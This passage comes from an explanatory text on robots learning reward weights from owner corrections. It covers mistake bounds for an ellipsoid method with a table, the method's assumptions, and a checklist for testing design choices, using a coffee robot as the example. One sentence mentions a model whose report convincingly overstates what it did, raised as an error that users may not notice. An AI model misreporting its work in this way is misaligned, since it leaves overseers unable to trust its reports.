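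With several features, the robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of weights that are still possible, and acts on its centre. Each surprise rules out half of the ellipsoid. The robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid round the rest, which has less volume than the old one but usually more than half. With d features, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), or only about 5% for ten features. Amin and colleagues showed that the total number of surprises is at most:

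2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

They also proved that, in the worst case, the number of surprises under any method is at least proportional to d × log(1/ε). The table uses ε = 0.1, where the unknown reward for a task can range from −1 to 1. The last column is a rough estimate from the argument behind this lower bound.

| Features | This method's maximum | Unavoidable in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 | About 5 |
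| 10 | 1,065 | About 17 |
| 30 | About 10,000 | About 50 |
| 100 | About 121,000 | About 170 |

The maximum number of corrections grows slightly faster than the square of the number of features, so a long list meant to guard against omissions may require many more corrections from the owner. With ten features and one correction a day, the corrections could continue for nearly three years. But the maximum holds for any number of tasks in any order, even if an adversary chooses them, and ordinary tasks should usually require fewer corrections.

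A machine that can choose its own tasks learns much faster. It can search for all the weights at once, halving the range of possible values for each weight with every demonstration, so about ten demonstrations would determine any number of weights to within 0.001. However, each demonstration would have to show what the person would do from every starting situation, in tasks designed for the purpose, so the process would be more like an examination than daily use.

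These results assume that the features are known and can express the true reward, and that the weights are bounded and do not change. They also assume that the person notices every loss greater than ε and then demonstrates the best behaviour. In practice, a person would show only one attempt. Amin and colleagues extended the method to this case by combining several corrections before each update, but the bound then also grows with 1/ε², so making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the bound by about 100.

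The bound also counts every surprise equally, whether it is a detour that wastes three seconds or a ruined laptop. It doesn't limit when surprises happen either, so a robot could work perfectly for years and make its worst mistake the first time it encounters a new kind of object. Amin and colleagues say that a poor choice the person doesn't notice arguably should not count as a mistake. That is reasonable for a slightly long route, but not for a slow leak behind a cupboard or a report in which a model convincingly overstates what it did.

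A designer can therefore leave a choice until the system is in use if people will notice the resulting errors, can easily undo them, and are available to correct the system. The preferred speed of a coffee robot meets these conditions. But the designer should specify in advance how far the robot must keep hot coffee from people, or have it stop and ask, because a single error could cause a serious burn.

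### A procedure for checking each choice

1. For each choice, write down its assumption, the sign that would show it to be wrong, and who could correct it.
2. Train a new system on the finished reward. Have people compare its behaviour with a reference policy in varied environments, including some that no training data came from.
3. List the errors that would be costly, permanent or hard to notice. Test for them far more often than they would occur in use, and do not leave them for users to discover.
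4. Let users correct the remaining errors, and record each surprise.
5. Find out which choice caused a surprise before collecting more feedback.

| Choice | Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human choice | People's mistakes are random | People make the same "mistake" repeatedly | Designer |
| Feature set | It includes everything relevant | No weights explain a correction, so the robot's confidence drops | Owner, by showing what is missing; designer or language model, by adding it |
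| Features from a language model | This owner has typical preferences | The owner objects to behaviour that most people would accept | Owner |
| Proxy task | Solving it requires the details people care about | Scenes that people judge differently get the same embedding | Designer |
| Training tasks | They cover what new owners care about | Some owners' feedback stops improving the reward | Designer, with tasks from those owners |
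| Principles and grading criteria | Graders apply them as the writers intended | The writers reject answers with high grades | Writers and graders |
| Environments considered | Those in use are similar | Measurements fall outside the range seen in training | Designer, or a user who answers the robot's question |

If the coffee robot carries a mug over a phone, for example, the owner can first correct the route a few times. If the robot then avoids the phone wherever it lies, the problem was a wrong weight, and the corrections have fixed it. If the robot avoids only that corner of the table, it probably has no feature for phones, and further corrections would teach it more about the corner. The designer then has to add the feature, or retrain the representation if the phone is visible in the camera images but not encoded in the embedding.
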